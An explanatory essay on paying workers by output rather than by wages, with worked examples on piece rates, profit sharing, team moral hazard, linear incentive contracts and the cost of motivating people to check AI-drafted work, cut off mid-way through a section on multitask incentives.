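# Paying workers by what they produce instead of by wages: design problems and effects on automation

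## What it means to pay by productivity

Output pay is pay that rises with what a worker or group of workers produces. Most employees instead receive a time wage, which is a fixed sum per hour, month or year, however much they get done. A fruit picker paid by the kilogram, a salesperson on commission and a machinist with a share in the firm's profits are all on output pay, though their employers have promised them different things. Economists have mostly studied how output pay affects effort, who takes a job and who stays in it. The form of pay could also make replacing workers with machines more or less attractive, because employers who pay by the hour may save a different amount from those who pay by the piece.

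### The schemes

The simplest form of output pay is the piece rate, a fixed sum for each unit a worker completes. A commission is similar but is calculated from money rather than units. *Glossary of Compensation Terms* (Yeast, 1998), a reference list from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives as examples a percentage of the value of sales and a percentage of the gross margin. A commission can be all of a worker's pay or an addition to a base wage, a fixed amount paid regardless of output.

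Under gain-sharing, the employer sets a goal for a group of workers in advance, such as a labour cost per unit, and pays the group part of the saving if it beats the goal. Yeast describes the payments as annual bonuses that do not change the basic wage rate. One version, the Scanlon plan, shares savings in labour cost.

A revenue share gives workers a fraction of the firm's sales. A profit share gives them a fraction of what remains after certain costs, and the agreement has to state which ones. This matters because an employer has more freedom to decide what counts as a cost than what counts as a sale.

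American statistics use a narrower definition of output pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Compensation Measures* counts piece rates, commissions and production bonuses as incentive-based pay, but excludes profit-sharing bonuses, which it classes as benefits because they do not depend directly on production. In the Bureau's *A look at incentive-based versus time-based pay in 2016* (2017), production workers averaged $20.58 an hour on incentive-based pay and $17.79 on time-based pay. This difference is weak evidence that changing the pay scheme would raise anyone's earnings, because the two groups may do different jobs, fast workers may seek out piece rates, and some of the extra pay may make up for a less certain income.

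### A workshop with two workers

Suppose a workshop makes a metal part, and each part adds $4 to revenue after materials. One worker makes 10 parts an hour and another makes 6. Both earn a time wage of $24. What the employer pays in labour for one part is the unit labour cost:

unit labour cost = hourly pay ÷ parts per hour

The labor cost per part is $24 ÷ 10 = $2.40 for the fast worker and $24 ÷ 6 = $4.00 for the slow worker. The employer keeps $1.60 on every part the fast worker makes, or $16 an hour. The employer keeps nothing from the slow worker's output, because six parts bring in $24, the same as the hourly wage.

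The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates national unit labour costs in the same way, as the ratio of hourly compensation to labour productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), hourly compensation in US nonfarm businesses rose at an annual rate of 2.6 per cent and output per hour at 1.4 per cent. Unit labour costs rose by the difference, 1.2 per cent.

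If the employer replaces the time wage with $2.40 a part, the fast worker still earns $24 an hour, but the slow worker earns $14.40. Unit labour cost is $2.40 whoever makes the part, so the slow worker now bears the cost of slowness instead of the employer. The employer previously had nothing to gain from keeping the slow worker, but now clears $9.60 an hour on that worker's parts.

### Three meanings of "what you produce"

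A piece rate pays people according to a count of what they produce, but the count doesn't determine the rate. At $1 a part, pay would still rise in exact proportion to output, and a fast worker who makes 10 parts an hour would earn $10 an hour.

Economists, however, usually take productivity to mean the value of the worker's marginal product. Marginal product is the extra output the firm gets from employing one more worker. OpenStax's *Key Concepts and Summary*, part of an introductory textbook, calculates its value by multiplying it by the price of the output. (A firm that must lower its price to sell more uses the extra revenue from selling one more unit instead of the price.) OpenStax's *The Theory of Labor Markets* gives as the "first rule of labor markets" that a profit-maximising firm never pays a worker more than this value. If the two workers in the workshop neither help nor hinder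 each other, the value is $40 an hour for the fast one and $24 for the slow one.

The same theory has firms hiring until the wage equals the value of the marginal product. In the textbook, then, pay by marginal product describes what competitive wages already are, at least for the last worker hired, rather than an alternative to them. The $24 wage equals the value of the slow worker's product but is $16 less than the value of the fast worker's. To pay both workers the full value through a piece rate, an employer would have to set the rate at $4 and would have nothing left for the rent.

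"What you produce" can also mean a share of the total. Together the two workers make 16 parts an hour, which bring in $64. If they split three quarters of that evenly, each gets $24, the same as the time wage, and nobody has to know who made which part. But an extra part adds $3 to their combined pay, and the worker who made it gets only $1.50 of that.

The slow worker therefore earns $14.40 an hour at the piece rate, $24 at the full value of marginal product, and $24 under the even share. The fast worker earns $24, $40 and $24, respectively. Anyone who proposes to pay people what they produce has to choose one of these methods.

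### Bad months and good ones

In a bad month, the workshop's revenue after materials can fall from $64 to $48 an hour. This happens if the price drops so that each part adds only $3, or if power cuts stop work a quarter of the time, so that the fast worker averages 7.5 parts an hour and the slow one 4.5. In a good month, with each part adding $5, revenue after materials is $80 an hour.

Each cell of the table gives the fast worker's hourly pay, then the slow worker's, then what the employer has left. The commission is 60 per cent of the value of a worker's own parts. The revenue share is three quarters of revenue after materials, split evenly between the workers. Under the profit share, each worker gets a base wage of $16 plus an equal share of half of what remains after base wages.

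| Scheme | Normal month | Part adds $3 | Output down a quarter | Part adds $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time wage | $24 / $24 / $16 | $24 / $24 / $0 | $24 / $24 / $0 | $24 / $24 / $32 |
| Piece rate | $24 / $14.40 / $25.60 | $24 / $14.40 / $9.60 | $18 / $10.80 / $19.20 | $24 / $14.40 / $41.60 |
| Commission | $24 / $14.40 / $25.60 | $18 / $10.80 / $19.20 | $18 / $10.80 / $19.20 | $30 / $18 / $32 |
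| Revenue share | $24 / $24 / $16 | $18 / $18 / $12 | $18 / $18 / $12 | $30 / $30 / $20 |
| Profit share | $24 / $24 / $16 | $20 / $20 / $8 | $20 / $20 / $8 | $28 / $28 / $24 |

Under a time wage, the employer bears any loss and keeps any gain. Workers' pay is safe as long as they keep their jobs, but an employer who has nothing left after paying them may soon lay them off. Under a piece rate, a fall in price doesn't affect workers' pay while orders continue, but a power cut that reduces their output by a quarter also reduces their pay by a quarter, through no fault of their own. A commission exposes workers to both falling prices and lost output, but it also gives them a share of the gain when prices rise, which under a piece rate goes entirely to the employer.

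Pay falls less under the profit share than under the revenue share here only because two thirds of it is fixed. The profit share itself halves, from $8 to $4, when revenue falls by a quarter. A rent increase would also reduce the profit share if the agreement counts rent as a cost, but it wouldn't affect a revenue share.

Under gain-sharing, the bonus depends on the goal. Suppose the goal is $3 of labour per part, the two workers' average cost at the time wage. If they raise their joint output from 16 parts an hour to 20, labour costs $48 instead of the $60 set by the goal. The workers split half of the $12 saving, so each earns $3 on top of the $24 wage. If output falls, they still earn $24. Changes in the price of a part don't affect their pay.

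### The legal floor

Minimum-wage law limits how much of this risk an employer can pass on to workers. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Overtime Compensation* allows an employer to pay by the hour, by the piece, by commission or by any mixture of these, provided that each week's pay divided by the hours worked comes to at least the minimum wage. Piece workers also get overtime, which is an extra half of their average hourly earnings for each hour beyond 40 in a week. In one of the regulations' examples, a piece worker guaranteed $11 an hour earns $491 in a 46-hour week. The employer has to raise that to $506 and then add $33 for the six hours of overtime.

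A floor of $15 an hour would raise the slow worker's pay in the workshop from $14.40 to $15 an hour and the unit labour cost of those parts to $2.50. Below 6.25 parts an hour, making more parts would no longer increase that worker's pay, so the piece rate would effectively become a time wage.

British law has a second route, open mainly to employers who do not know which hours people work, as with some home workers. Under the UK government's *Minimum wage for different types of work*, the employer tests how many pieces an average worker completes in an hour, divides that by 1.2 to leave a margin for beginners, and divides the minimum wage by the result. If strawberry pickers average 24 kilograms an hour, dividing by 1.2 gives 20, and a minimum wage of £12.21 (the main rate for 2025–26) works out at 62p a kilogram after rounding up. A picker of average speed then makes £14.88 an hour. One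 who picks 15 kilograms makes £9.30, and the employer owes nothing more. This "fair rate" protects the worker of average speed rather than each worker in each week, as the American rule does.

### Arguments for leaving the wage behind

Piece rates were once common in factories but are now much less so. The best-known academic proposal for changing how workers are paid came from the economist Martin Weitzman, who argued in the 1980s that firms should pay workers a share of revenue or profit. Arguments outside academic journals have been less rigorous.

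In *Thinking Clearly About Piece-Work*, the programmer and activist Aaron Swartz (2012) responds to a friend who planned a book on the harm that a return of piecework would do. He starts with how workers and owners divide the surplus a company earns on what it sells. Workers with all the bargaining power would demand a large sum for each unit, while owners with all the power would pay just enough to keep people turning up. To a first approximation, then, workers with more bargaining power get piecework and those with less get wages. Swartz allows that wages also insure workers, who can hold only a job or two, while an investor can hold many companies. Wages compress pay as well. He estimates that the best programmers are ten times as productive as the worst but earn perhaps two or three times as much. He argues that a government could provide both the insurance and the compression through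 social insurance and progressive taxes, leaving piece workers free to choose their own hours.

The first step of the argument is the weakest. The slow worker in the workshop receives all the revenue from those six parts under the time wage, and 60 per cent under the piece rate. Bargaining power sets the level of pay under any scheme, and many piece workers, in garment factories and at home, have very little of it. The points about insurance and compression are stronger. Swartz also concedes that most jobs have no product concrete enough to count, so his argument applies only to work that is already close to piecework.

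A 2015 post on the economics site Econlib asked how much the spread of earnings would increase if pay were exactly proportional to each worker's actual productivity. In the workshop it has to increase because pay starts out equal, and dividing the same $48 an hour of wages 10 to 6 gives $30 and $18. Several readers replied that the spread might shrink across a whole economy because some managers are paid far more than they contribute. The direction depends on whether present gaps in pay are narrower or wider than the gaps in productivity. The thread offers anecdotes about this, such as dishwashers who did twice the work of others for slightly more money, but no data. The better replies questioned whether each worker's productivity can be measured. A shelf stocker can work faster by shoving goods anywhere they fit, and a measure of speed would not detect the problem. One teacher pointed out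 that classroom productivity depends on other people to recruit the students and send the bills.

The argument returned in 2026, this time about AI. Suppose a software tool lets the workshop's fast worker make 20 parts an hour. On the time wage, the worker still earns $24 an hour, while the employer's share rises from $16 to $56. At $2.40 a part, the worker earns $48 and the employer keeps $32, as long as the employer doesn't change the rate. Yeast lists "runaway rate" as an old term among personnel managers for a piece rate that new technology has made generous.

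The Tech Workers Coalition's *If you're 10x more productive with AI* (2026) gives an example of how a time wage divides the gains from AI. A worker produces €5 of value for €2 in pay, and the owner keeps €3. With AI, the worker produces €50 of value, still for €2, so the owner keeps €48. The article proposes that workers cut their hours and does not mention a piece rate. Labor Notes' *Labor's Answer to A.I.?* also calls for taking the gains as time off, on the grounds that the standard American working week has not shortened since 1940.

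Some executives have also started to ask how to divide productivity gains between companies and workers. Burleigh (2026), in *Companies are cashing in on AI productivity gains*, reported on a *Fortune* conference panel in October where Amanda Poole, chief people officer of the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, imagined a 20 per cent gain in productivity. "What part are we going to take back as a company," she asked, and what part would it give back? Poole had no answer yet, and she was thinking more about employees' well-being than their pay. Maggie Hulce of the job site Indeed said employees there save six hours a week each, time the company hopes they will spend on creative work. None of the four executives Burleigh quotes proposed paying by output.

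Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, reported that labour's share of US income had hit its low before any AI boom. A falling share need not mean falling pay. Tabarrok (2026), in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, compares ten years of growth at 5 per cent with ten at 2 per cent. The faster economy ends up about 34 per cent larger, so labour's share could drop from 60 per cent to about 45 without leaving workers as a group worse off than in the slower economy. In the workshop example, 60 per cent of the fast worker's $40 is $24, and 45 per cent of $80 is $36. Baker (2026), in *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom*, regards sharing the gains as the easy part. US productivity grew by roughly 3 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973 and most people's wages rose quickly, which he attributes mainly to unions. Those were mostly time wages, so workers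 can share in higher productivity without having their pay tied to output.

The Coalition credits the worker with the whole €50, although the software plainly contributed. This gap in its calculation matters for anyone who does want such a scheme. Removing the software would lose €45, while removing the worker would lose all €50 if the software cannot run itself. The two losses add up to €95, nearly twice the amount there is to divide.

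## The theory of measuring what one worker adds

Two movers carry a piano upstairs for $100. Neither can lift it alone, so the job would earn nothing if either stayed home, and each mover's marginal product is the whole $100. An employer who paid each mover their marginal product would spend $200 on a job that brings in $100. The same double counting occurs, to a lesser degree, with the worker and the AI tool, whose separate contributions added up to €95 on €50 of output.

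When workers can replace each other, marginal product understates their contribution instead of overstating it. If either of two receptionists could cover a hotel's front desk alone, the hotel loses nothing by sending one home. Each has a marginal product of zero, even though the desk would close if both left. Paying all workers their marginal product can therefore cost more than the firm takes in, or leave people who do necessary work with nothing.

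### Dividing a joint product

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a total among the people who produced it together. Each worker's share is the amount by which the total rises when they arrive, averaged over every possible order in which the workers could arrive one at a time. The first mover to arrive adds nothing and the second adds $100. Each mover is second in half the orders, so each gets $50. The receptionists also split their total evenly, but the first to arrive adds all of it by opening the desk, and the second adds nothing.

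In symbols, let v(S) be what a group S would produce with nobody else there. Out of n workers, worker i gets

share of i = sum over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S without i, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of people in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the people in S arrive before i.

*The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides on game theory by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives a theorem that the average is the only division of the full total that meets three conditions. Interchangeable workers get equal shares, a worker who adds nothing to any group gets nothing, and a worker's share of two jobs combined equals the sum of that worker's shares of each. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced conditions of this kind to define what a player can expect from a cooperative game,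 according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*.

The rule settles the AI example. The worker alone makes €5, the software alone makes nothing, and together they make €50. The worker adds €5 when arriving first and €50 when arriving second, so the worker is credited with the average, €27.50, and the software's owner gets the other €22.50. If the software could produce €40 of work by itself, the worker arriving second would add only €10, and the worker's share would drop to €7.50. The two would still produce €50 a day in the same way as before, but the worker's share would be smaller because it depends partly on what the software could produce without the worker.

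The formula is hard to apply in practice because it needs the output of every possible group of workers. A team of ten has 1,023 such groups and a team of twenty has more than a million, but a firm sees only a handful of them at work. When someone is off sick, the manager learns what the rest produce without that person. But a hospital would not staff an operating theatre with only an anaesthetist and a porter to measure what the two produce together.

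### Teams that keep everything they make

A fair division can still give people too little reason to work. Under the workshop's even revenue share, a worker who made an extra part got only half of what it added to the pair's pay. Economists call it moral hazard when people work less, or differently, because the employer cannot see their effort or does not pay for it.

Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) proves that, under fairly general conditions, no pay formula can fix this. In its model, everyone can see the team's total output but nobody can see who contributed what, and the team divides exactly that total among its members. Under any such rule, at least one member gains by working less than the amount best for the team as a whole.

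Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of teaching notes, gives a short version of the argument and a full one. For the short version, consider the level of effort that is best for the team. At that level, a little more effort from any member would add exactly as much output as it costs that member:

extra output = extra cost of effort

Each member, however, weighs the cost against extra pay, and stops where

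(member's slice of an extra dollar) × extra output = extra cost of effort

Both equations can hold for every member only if each member receives the whole dollar. A team that divides exactly what it makes can't do this, because it has only one dollar to give out for each dollar it earns.

Border calls this a "fake proof" because it covers only rules under which pay changes smoothly with output. A team could instead agree to cut everyone's pay sharply if output falls just short of the best level. Suppose output is $1 short. Any member might have caused the shortfall by slacking, and nobody knows who did, so the rule has to deter all of them. Each member's pay must fall by at least the value of the effort that member would have saved, which is about $1 near the best level. In a team of ten, total pay must therefore fall by about $10. But the team hands out everything it makes, so total pay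 falls by only $1.

Splitting output evenly among workers can cause a large loss. Suppose a worker who produces e dollars of output an hour bears an effort cost equivalent to e²/40 dollars. The next dollar of output then costs e/20 dollars in effort, so extra output is worth the effort up to $20 an hour. At that level, effort costs $10, which leaves a surplus of $10 per worker. If two workers split their output evenly, each gets 50 cents of every extra dollar they produce and stops at $10 of output, so the surplus per worker falls to $7.50. With ten workers, each stops at $2 and the surplus per worker is $1.90.

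The solution is to let the workers' total pay differ from what the team makes. In Border's example, each of the two workers gets $15 if they reach a target of the full $40, and nothing otherwise. A worker who does a fair share of the work ends up $5 ahead after the cost of effort, and one who slacks gets nothing. The remaining $10 has to go to someone outside the team. Holmström's explanation for why firms have owners is that partly separating ownership from labour gives a firm an advantage over a partnership whose members share all the output.

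The target has its own weaknesses. If each worker expects the other to do nothing, both stay idle, because reaching $40 alone would take $40 worth of effort for a $15 payment. The owner also gains if output falls just short of the target, keeping $39 at an output of $39 instead of $10 at $40. That gain is more than enough to bribe one of the workers to slow down. A team without an owner would have to promise to destroy its output after a shortfall, and would want to renegotiate once one happened. Notes headed *Holmstrom (1999)* raise this last objection and give the alternative that Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz proposed in 1972, having somebody monitor the members individually.

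Holmström's result also assumes that members care only about their average pay. Rasmusen (1987) showed that it can fail if they dislike risk. After a shortfall, for instance, the team could choose one member by lot, fine that person heavily and give the money to the others. The team still hands out everything it makes, but a cautious member will work hard to avoid the draw. Few people would probably accept a job on these terms.

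### Luck, and the time wage as insurance

Measuring individuals instead of teams adds another difficulty, because a worker's measured output depends partly on luck, which sometimes comes from the measuring itself. Ought's *Markets for microtasks with uncertain rewards* describes someone who sets aside $100 to improve a Wikipedia page and receives about 500 edits, some of which undo others. The average edit earns 20 cents, and judging its value carefully can cost more than that. The payer could instead evaluate a random 1 per cent of edits, pay 100 times the value of each, and pay nothing for the rest. Editors would then earn the right amount on average, and evaluation would cost 99 per cent less. But someone who makes ten good edits would have a 90 per cent chance of earning nothing.

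The standard way to put a price on such risk is the linear contract, in which pay is a base wage β plus a share α of measured output x. Output is effort plus luck, x = e + ε, where the luck ε averages zero and has variance σ². The worker's cost of effort is ce²/2. A number r measures dislike of risk: the worker values an uncertain income at its average minus r/2 times its variance. The employer cares only about the average. The contract is then worth

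to the worker: β + αe − ce²/2 − rα²σ²/2

to the employer: (1 − α)e − β

The worker raises effort until the next unit costs as much as it pays, which means ce = α, or e = α/c. The base wage has no effect on this choice. It only moves money between the two sides, and it drops out when the two values are added together:

total = e − ce²/2 − rα²σ²/2 = α/c − α²/(2c) − rα²σ²/2

Raising α slightly changes the total by 1/c − α/c − rασ². At the best share this is zero, and rearranging gives

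α = 1 ÷ (1 + rcσ²)

Holmström (2016) derives the same formula in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*. The best share is smaller when workers dislike risk more, when luck matters more, and when extra effort gets harder more quickly. If the worker doesn't mind risk at all, r is zero and the best share is 100 per cent. The worker then in effect rents the job, paying the employer a fixed sum and keeping everything else.

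Suppose a worker could otherwise earn a time wage of $24 an hour, and let x be output beyond what the worker would produce on that wage. Effort costs the same as in the team example, so c = 1/20. Luck has a standard deviation of $10 an hour, so σ² = 100, and r is 0.2. Then rcσ² = 0.2 × 0.05 × 100 = 1, and the best share is one half.

| Share of extra output paid | Extra output | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Total gain |
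|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (time wage) | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 25% | $5 | $0.63 | $0.63 | $3.75 |
| 50% | $10 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| 75% | $15 | $5.63 | $5.63 | $3.75 |
| 100% | $20 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $0 |

At the half share, a base wage of $24 brings average pay to $29 an hour. Half of the extra $5 makes up for effort and half for the swings in pay, so the worker is exactly as well off as on the time wage, while the employer gets $10 of extra output for $5. Paying the worker the full value of extra output would double that output to $20. But the worker would then need an average of $20 an hour more than the time wage to make up for the effort and the risk, so the employer would gain nothing.

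On this view, the time wage is partly the insurance that Swartz described, which the worker pays for by giving up a share of the gains. Like other insurance, it weakens the motive to take care.

The worker in the table is very cautious and would give up $10 an hour to avoid the luck. If r were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the best share would be 91 per cent. Employers don't know each worker's r, so the formula is more useful for predicting which jobs should have more output pay than for setting a rate.

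The example also shows how much better measurement is worth. If three quarters of the variance comes from power cuts, and the employer logs them and adjusts for them, the remaining variance is 25, the best share rises to 80 per cent, and the total gain rises from $5 to $8. Under Holmström's general "informativeness principle", an extra measure is worth using if and only if it reveals something further about what the worker did. A colleague's output can qualify, because a bad hour for both workers points to the power supply rather than to either of them. But paying co-workers by comparison also gives them a reason to withhold help from each other or to agree to work less hard.

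Under the contract, pay rises in a straight line with output. James Mirrlees showed that when luck follows a bell curve, an employer could do almost perfectly with a flat wage and a severe penalty for extremely low output, which a diligent worker would hardly ever suffer. Nobody pays people this way, and Holmström and Paul Milgrom's explanation in 1987 was that real workers can see how they are doing and adjust. A salesperson with a monthly target who has already reached it, or has no hope of reaching it, will push the next sale into the following month. A constant commission makes every sale worth the same whenever it happens.

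Most employees have fixed pay, according to Holmström. He attributes this partly to risk, but more to the quality of the performance measures and to the multitask problem, in which paying for the measurable part of a job draws effort away from the rest.

### Output that an AI drafts

Companies that prepare data for machine learning often ask workers to check an AI's answers. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models this work when pay depends on whether the final answer is right. The AI errs with probability p. The worker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, at a cost c(e), and catches an error with probability q(e). A worker who makes no effort submits the AI's answer unchanged. The final answer is wrong only if the AI errs and the worker misses the error, so it is right with probability 1 − p + p q(e).

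If the employer pays a reward R for each correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, the worker expects

R × [1 − p + p q(e)] − c(e)

A little more effort raises expected pay by R p q'(e) and costs c'(e), where the dash marks the rate at which a quantity rises with effort. A worker who doesn't mind risk stops where the two are equal. An employer who wants effort e therefore has to set

R = c'(e) ÷ (p q'(e))

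The error rate appears only in the denominator, so cutting errors from 20 per cent to 1 per cent multiplies the reward by 20 and leaves c'(e) and q'(e) unchanged. At 1 per cent, the worker gets paid for 99 of every 100 answers without reading them, and attention can affect only the remaining one.

Yin and colleagues use the simple forms q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2 in their examples. Suppose costs are in dollars and the employer wants an effort of 0.8. That effort catches 80 per cent of errors and costs the worker 32 cents an answer.

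| AI error rate | Reward per correct answer | Average pay per answer | Errors caught per 1,000 answers | Pay per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $4 | $3.84 | 160 | $24 |
| 5% | $16 | $15.84 | 40 | $396 |
| 1% | $80 | $79.84 | 8 | $9,980 |

The last column rises about 400-fold while the reward rises 20-fold, because the employer pays more for each answer and gets fewer corrections. The effort still costs 32 cents an answer, or $40 for each caught error even when the AI errs only 1 per cent of the time.

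The gap depends on assuming that pay cannot go below zero. Workers respond to the difference between the pay for a right answer and a wrong one, so $1 for a right answer and a $79 fine for a wrong one would motivate them as much as $80 and nothing. Average pay would be only 84 cents. But a careful worker would still be fined $79 on two answers in every thousand, and few people could afford to take the job.

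Yin and colleagues also prove a broader result that covers bonuses for high accuracy, random spot checks and comparisons with other workers. If pay depends only on which answers are right, the cost of sustaining effort rises without limit as errors become rare. But the minimum cost they establish for these schemes grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the error rate. That logarithm less than triples as the error rate falls from 20 per cent to 1 per cent. Their proof also requires a single payment rule to work at every error rate.

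An employer who knows the error rate can pay much less than $80 an answer. Suppose the AI errs 1 per cent of the time and the worker gets $97.54 for a batch of 100 answers if all of them are right, and nothing otherwise. The worker again does best by choosing an effort of 0.8, and average pay is 80 cents an answer. The drawback, familiar from the linear contract, is that a careful worker goes unpaid for 18 per cent of batches. The employer also has to verify every answer in the batch, and the batches have to grow as errors become rarer.

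The remedy that Yin and colleagues propose is to plant errors. In a fraction ρ of tasks, the employer makes the AI give a wrong answer on purpose and pays a bonus b if the worker corrects it. The worker can't tell which tasks these are, and so has to check them all. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, effort now satisfies

ρ b q'(e) = c'(e)

and p has disappeared. With one planted error in 20 tasks, an effort of 0.8 needs a bonus of $16, or 64 cents per task on average, whether the AI errs 20 per cent of the time or almost never. Ordinary spot checks do not have this effect, because most of them fall on answers that the AI had already got right.

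The scheme works only if the planted errors look like real ones. An employer can alter the AI's answers, which is cheap but may leave a pattern that workers learn to spot. Reusing past AI mistakes that people have corrected is safer but requires a stock of them. In simulations, Yin and colleagues' full method, which also chooses which items to send to people, reached the same statistical precision as the alternatives for about 80 per cent less money on election-survey data and 70 per cent less on protein data. The simulated workers behaved as the model assumes, so these results show what the method would save if the theory is right.

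In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described the basic problem as the "human-AI contracting paradox". The cost of motivating people to inspect an AI's work "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better", Cachon says in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports that in their model, even where a person and an AI together would do the best work, a rational firm may put off adopting a better AI, drop the human check and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) had already found that an employer who needs a person's effort may invest less in making the AI reliable.

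Knowledge at Wharton also reports that oversight costs less when people can tell where an AI is likely to fail. Suppose an AI is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and all its errors fall in a recognisable tenth of its tasks. The error rate within that tenth is 10 per cent, so by the formula the reward needed there is $8 instead of $80, and the other tasks need no checking.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. They also gave the AI too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, and it is not clear that rewarding accuracy would fix that. The best policy in the study let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the uncertain ones. Workers may also misjudge how good the AI is, whereas the incentive-collapse model assumes they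 know p exactly. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how such misjudgements determine whether a better AI produces better joint work.

### When the worker can hand over the whole job

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses both how often to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result. The worker's payoff is linear in the share of tasks handed over, so the best share is always none or all. Workers therefore do everything by hand, hand everything over and check it, or hand everything over unchecked. A small change in ability can switch a worker from one of these to another.

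A small change in the effort a task takes can move a worker who cannot spot AI errors from doing every task by hand to giving every task to the AI. In the paper's main illustration, the worker succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent. Success is worth 14 more than failure to the worker, who therefore loses 14 × 0.10 = 1.4 by handing over the task but saves the effort of doing it. If that effort is worth 1.3, a worker who cannot spot AI errors at all does every task by hand. If it is worth 1.5, the same worker gives every task to the AI and gains 0.1 from the switch. The employer, for whom success is worth 26 more than failure, loses 2.6 and recovers only 0.45 through the worker's lighter load.

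Output pay can undo this. An extra reward of 2 for each success would make handing over cost the worker 1.6, more than the 1.5 it saves, so the worker would go back to doing the task by hand. The employer would pay out 1.5 per task on average to avoid a loss of 2.15. But a worker with an effort cost of 2 would need a reward three times as large, and one with an effort cost of 1.3 would collect the same reward without changing how they work. Huang and colleagues find that a uniform reward helps with some workers and not with others. They also consider paying for checking instead of output, where the employer can observe the checking. This makes more workers check what they hand over.

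Huang and colleagues fit their model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays, counting a reading as correct only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician was right on 44.7 per cent of cases alone and 39.5 per cent with the AI, but took about a third less time with it, and so produced roughly 30 per cent more correct readings an hour. A clinician paid per reading would earn more with the AI, even if only correct readings were paid for, but a larger proportion of patients would get a wrong one. One clinician and 38 cases are weak evidence about radiology, and Huang and colleagues offer the exercise only as an illustration. But it shows that paying for correct results still rewards speed as well as care.

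Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, ask what an employer does when careful work costs more to motivate. In their model, a worker can be careful, which always produces a good result, or do the minimum, which produces one with probability q. The employer sees only the result and cannot pay less than zero. For care to be worth the worker's effort, the pay for a good result must be at least the difference in effort cost between careful and minimal work, divided by 1 − q. Fahn and colleagues assume, citing studies of writing and customer support, that AI saves more effort on minimal work than on careful work, which widens that difference.

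Suppose a good result is worth $30 to an employer. Careful work always produces one, and minimal work produces one 60 per cent of the time. Careful work costs the worker $10 in effort and minimal work costs $4, so the employer must pay $6 ÷ 0.4 = $15 for a good result to make care worthwhile for the worker. That leaves the employer $15. Hiring someone to do minimal work for $4 would bring in $18 on average and leave $14, so the employer pays for care. Now suppose AI cuts the two effort costs to $9 and $2. The employer would have to pay $17.50 for a good result to get careful work, which would leave $12.50, while minimal work at $2 would leave $16. The employer switches to minimal work and gains $1, but the worker's gain falls from $5 to zero. Together they are $4 worse off than before, even though AI made both kinds of work easier.

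## The theory of how workers respond to being measured

A machinist paid per part can make more parts by working harder, or by skipping tasks that nobody counts, such as checking the machine's settings. The linear contract model treats measured output as effort plus luck, so it leaves out the second response. It also leaves out workers who hide how fast they could work and workers who choose an employer based on how it pays.

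### Work that nobody counts

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard account of the multitask problem. It starts from a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested. The opponents thought a fixed salary would do less harm. The model shows that they can be right even if the tests are accurate and teachers respond strongly to money.

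The theory assumes that attention spent on one task is lost to another. It also assumes that people do not dislike all work, so they will work up to some limit for a flat wage. Within that limit, they don't mind how they divide their time, so they follow instructions. Rewarding one task gives them a reason to favor it over the others.

Suppose the workshop's fast worker has an eight-hour day and makes 10 parts an hour while cutting. A sound part adds $4 to revenue and a faulty one adds nothing, but faults appear only months later. If the worker never checks the machine, 50 per cent of the parts are sound. An hour of checking raises that to 80 per cent, and two hours raise it to 100 per cent.

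| Hours checking | Hours cutting | Parts made | Sound parts | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 80 | 40 | $160 |
| 1 | 7 | 70 | 56 | $224 |
| 2 | 6 | 60 | 60 | $240 |
| 3 | 5 | 50 | 50 | $200 |

On a time wage, the worker has no reason to refuse an instruction to spend two hours checking, and the day's work is worth $240. If the employer pays by the part instead, the worker stops checking and works a quarter harder, doing ten ordinary hours' work in the day. The worker makes 100 parts, but only 50 are sound, and they are worth $200. If the extra exertion costs the worker the equivalent of $20, the worker and employer together are $60 worse off than under the time wage, although recorded output rises from 60 parts to 100. Lowering the rate would not solve this, because even at a cent a part the worker would lose money by checking, and would have little reason to work harder.

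Holmström and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential and competes fully with the measured one for the worker's attention, the best linear contract is a flat wage. This holds even if the worker does not mind risk, although dislike of risk was the only reason in the linear contract for paying less than the full value of output. They use the result to explain why contracts for remodelling a home rarely penalise lateness, though lateness is easy to measure. A builder who hurried would skimp on details that the owner cannot write into a contract. Commercial contracts often penalise lateness because commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality.

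Where the tasks compete only partly, some reward for the measured one may still make sense. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, Holmström and Milgrom's formula amounts to

best rate = value of one more part − (minutes of checking it displaces × value of a minute of checking)

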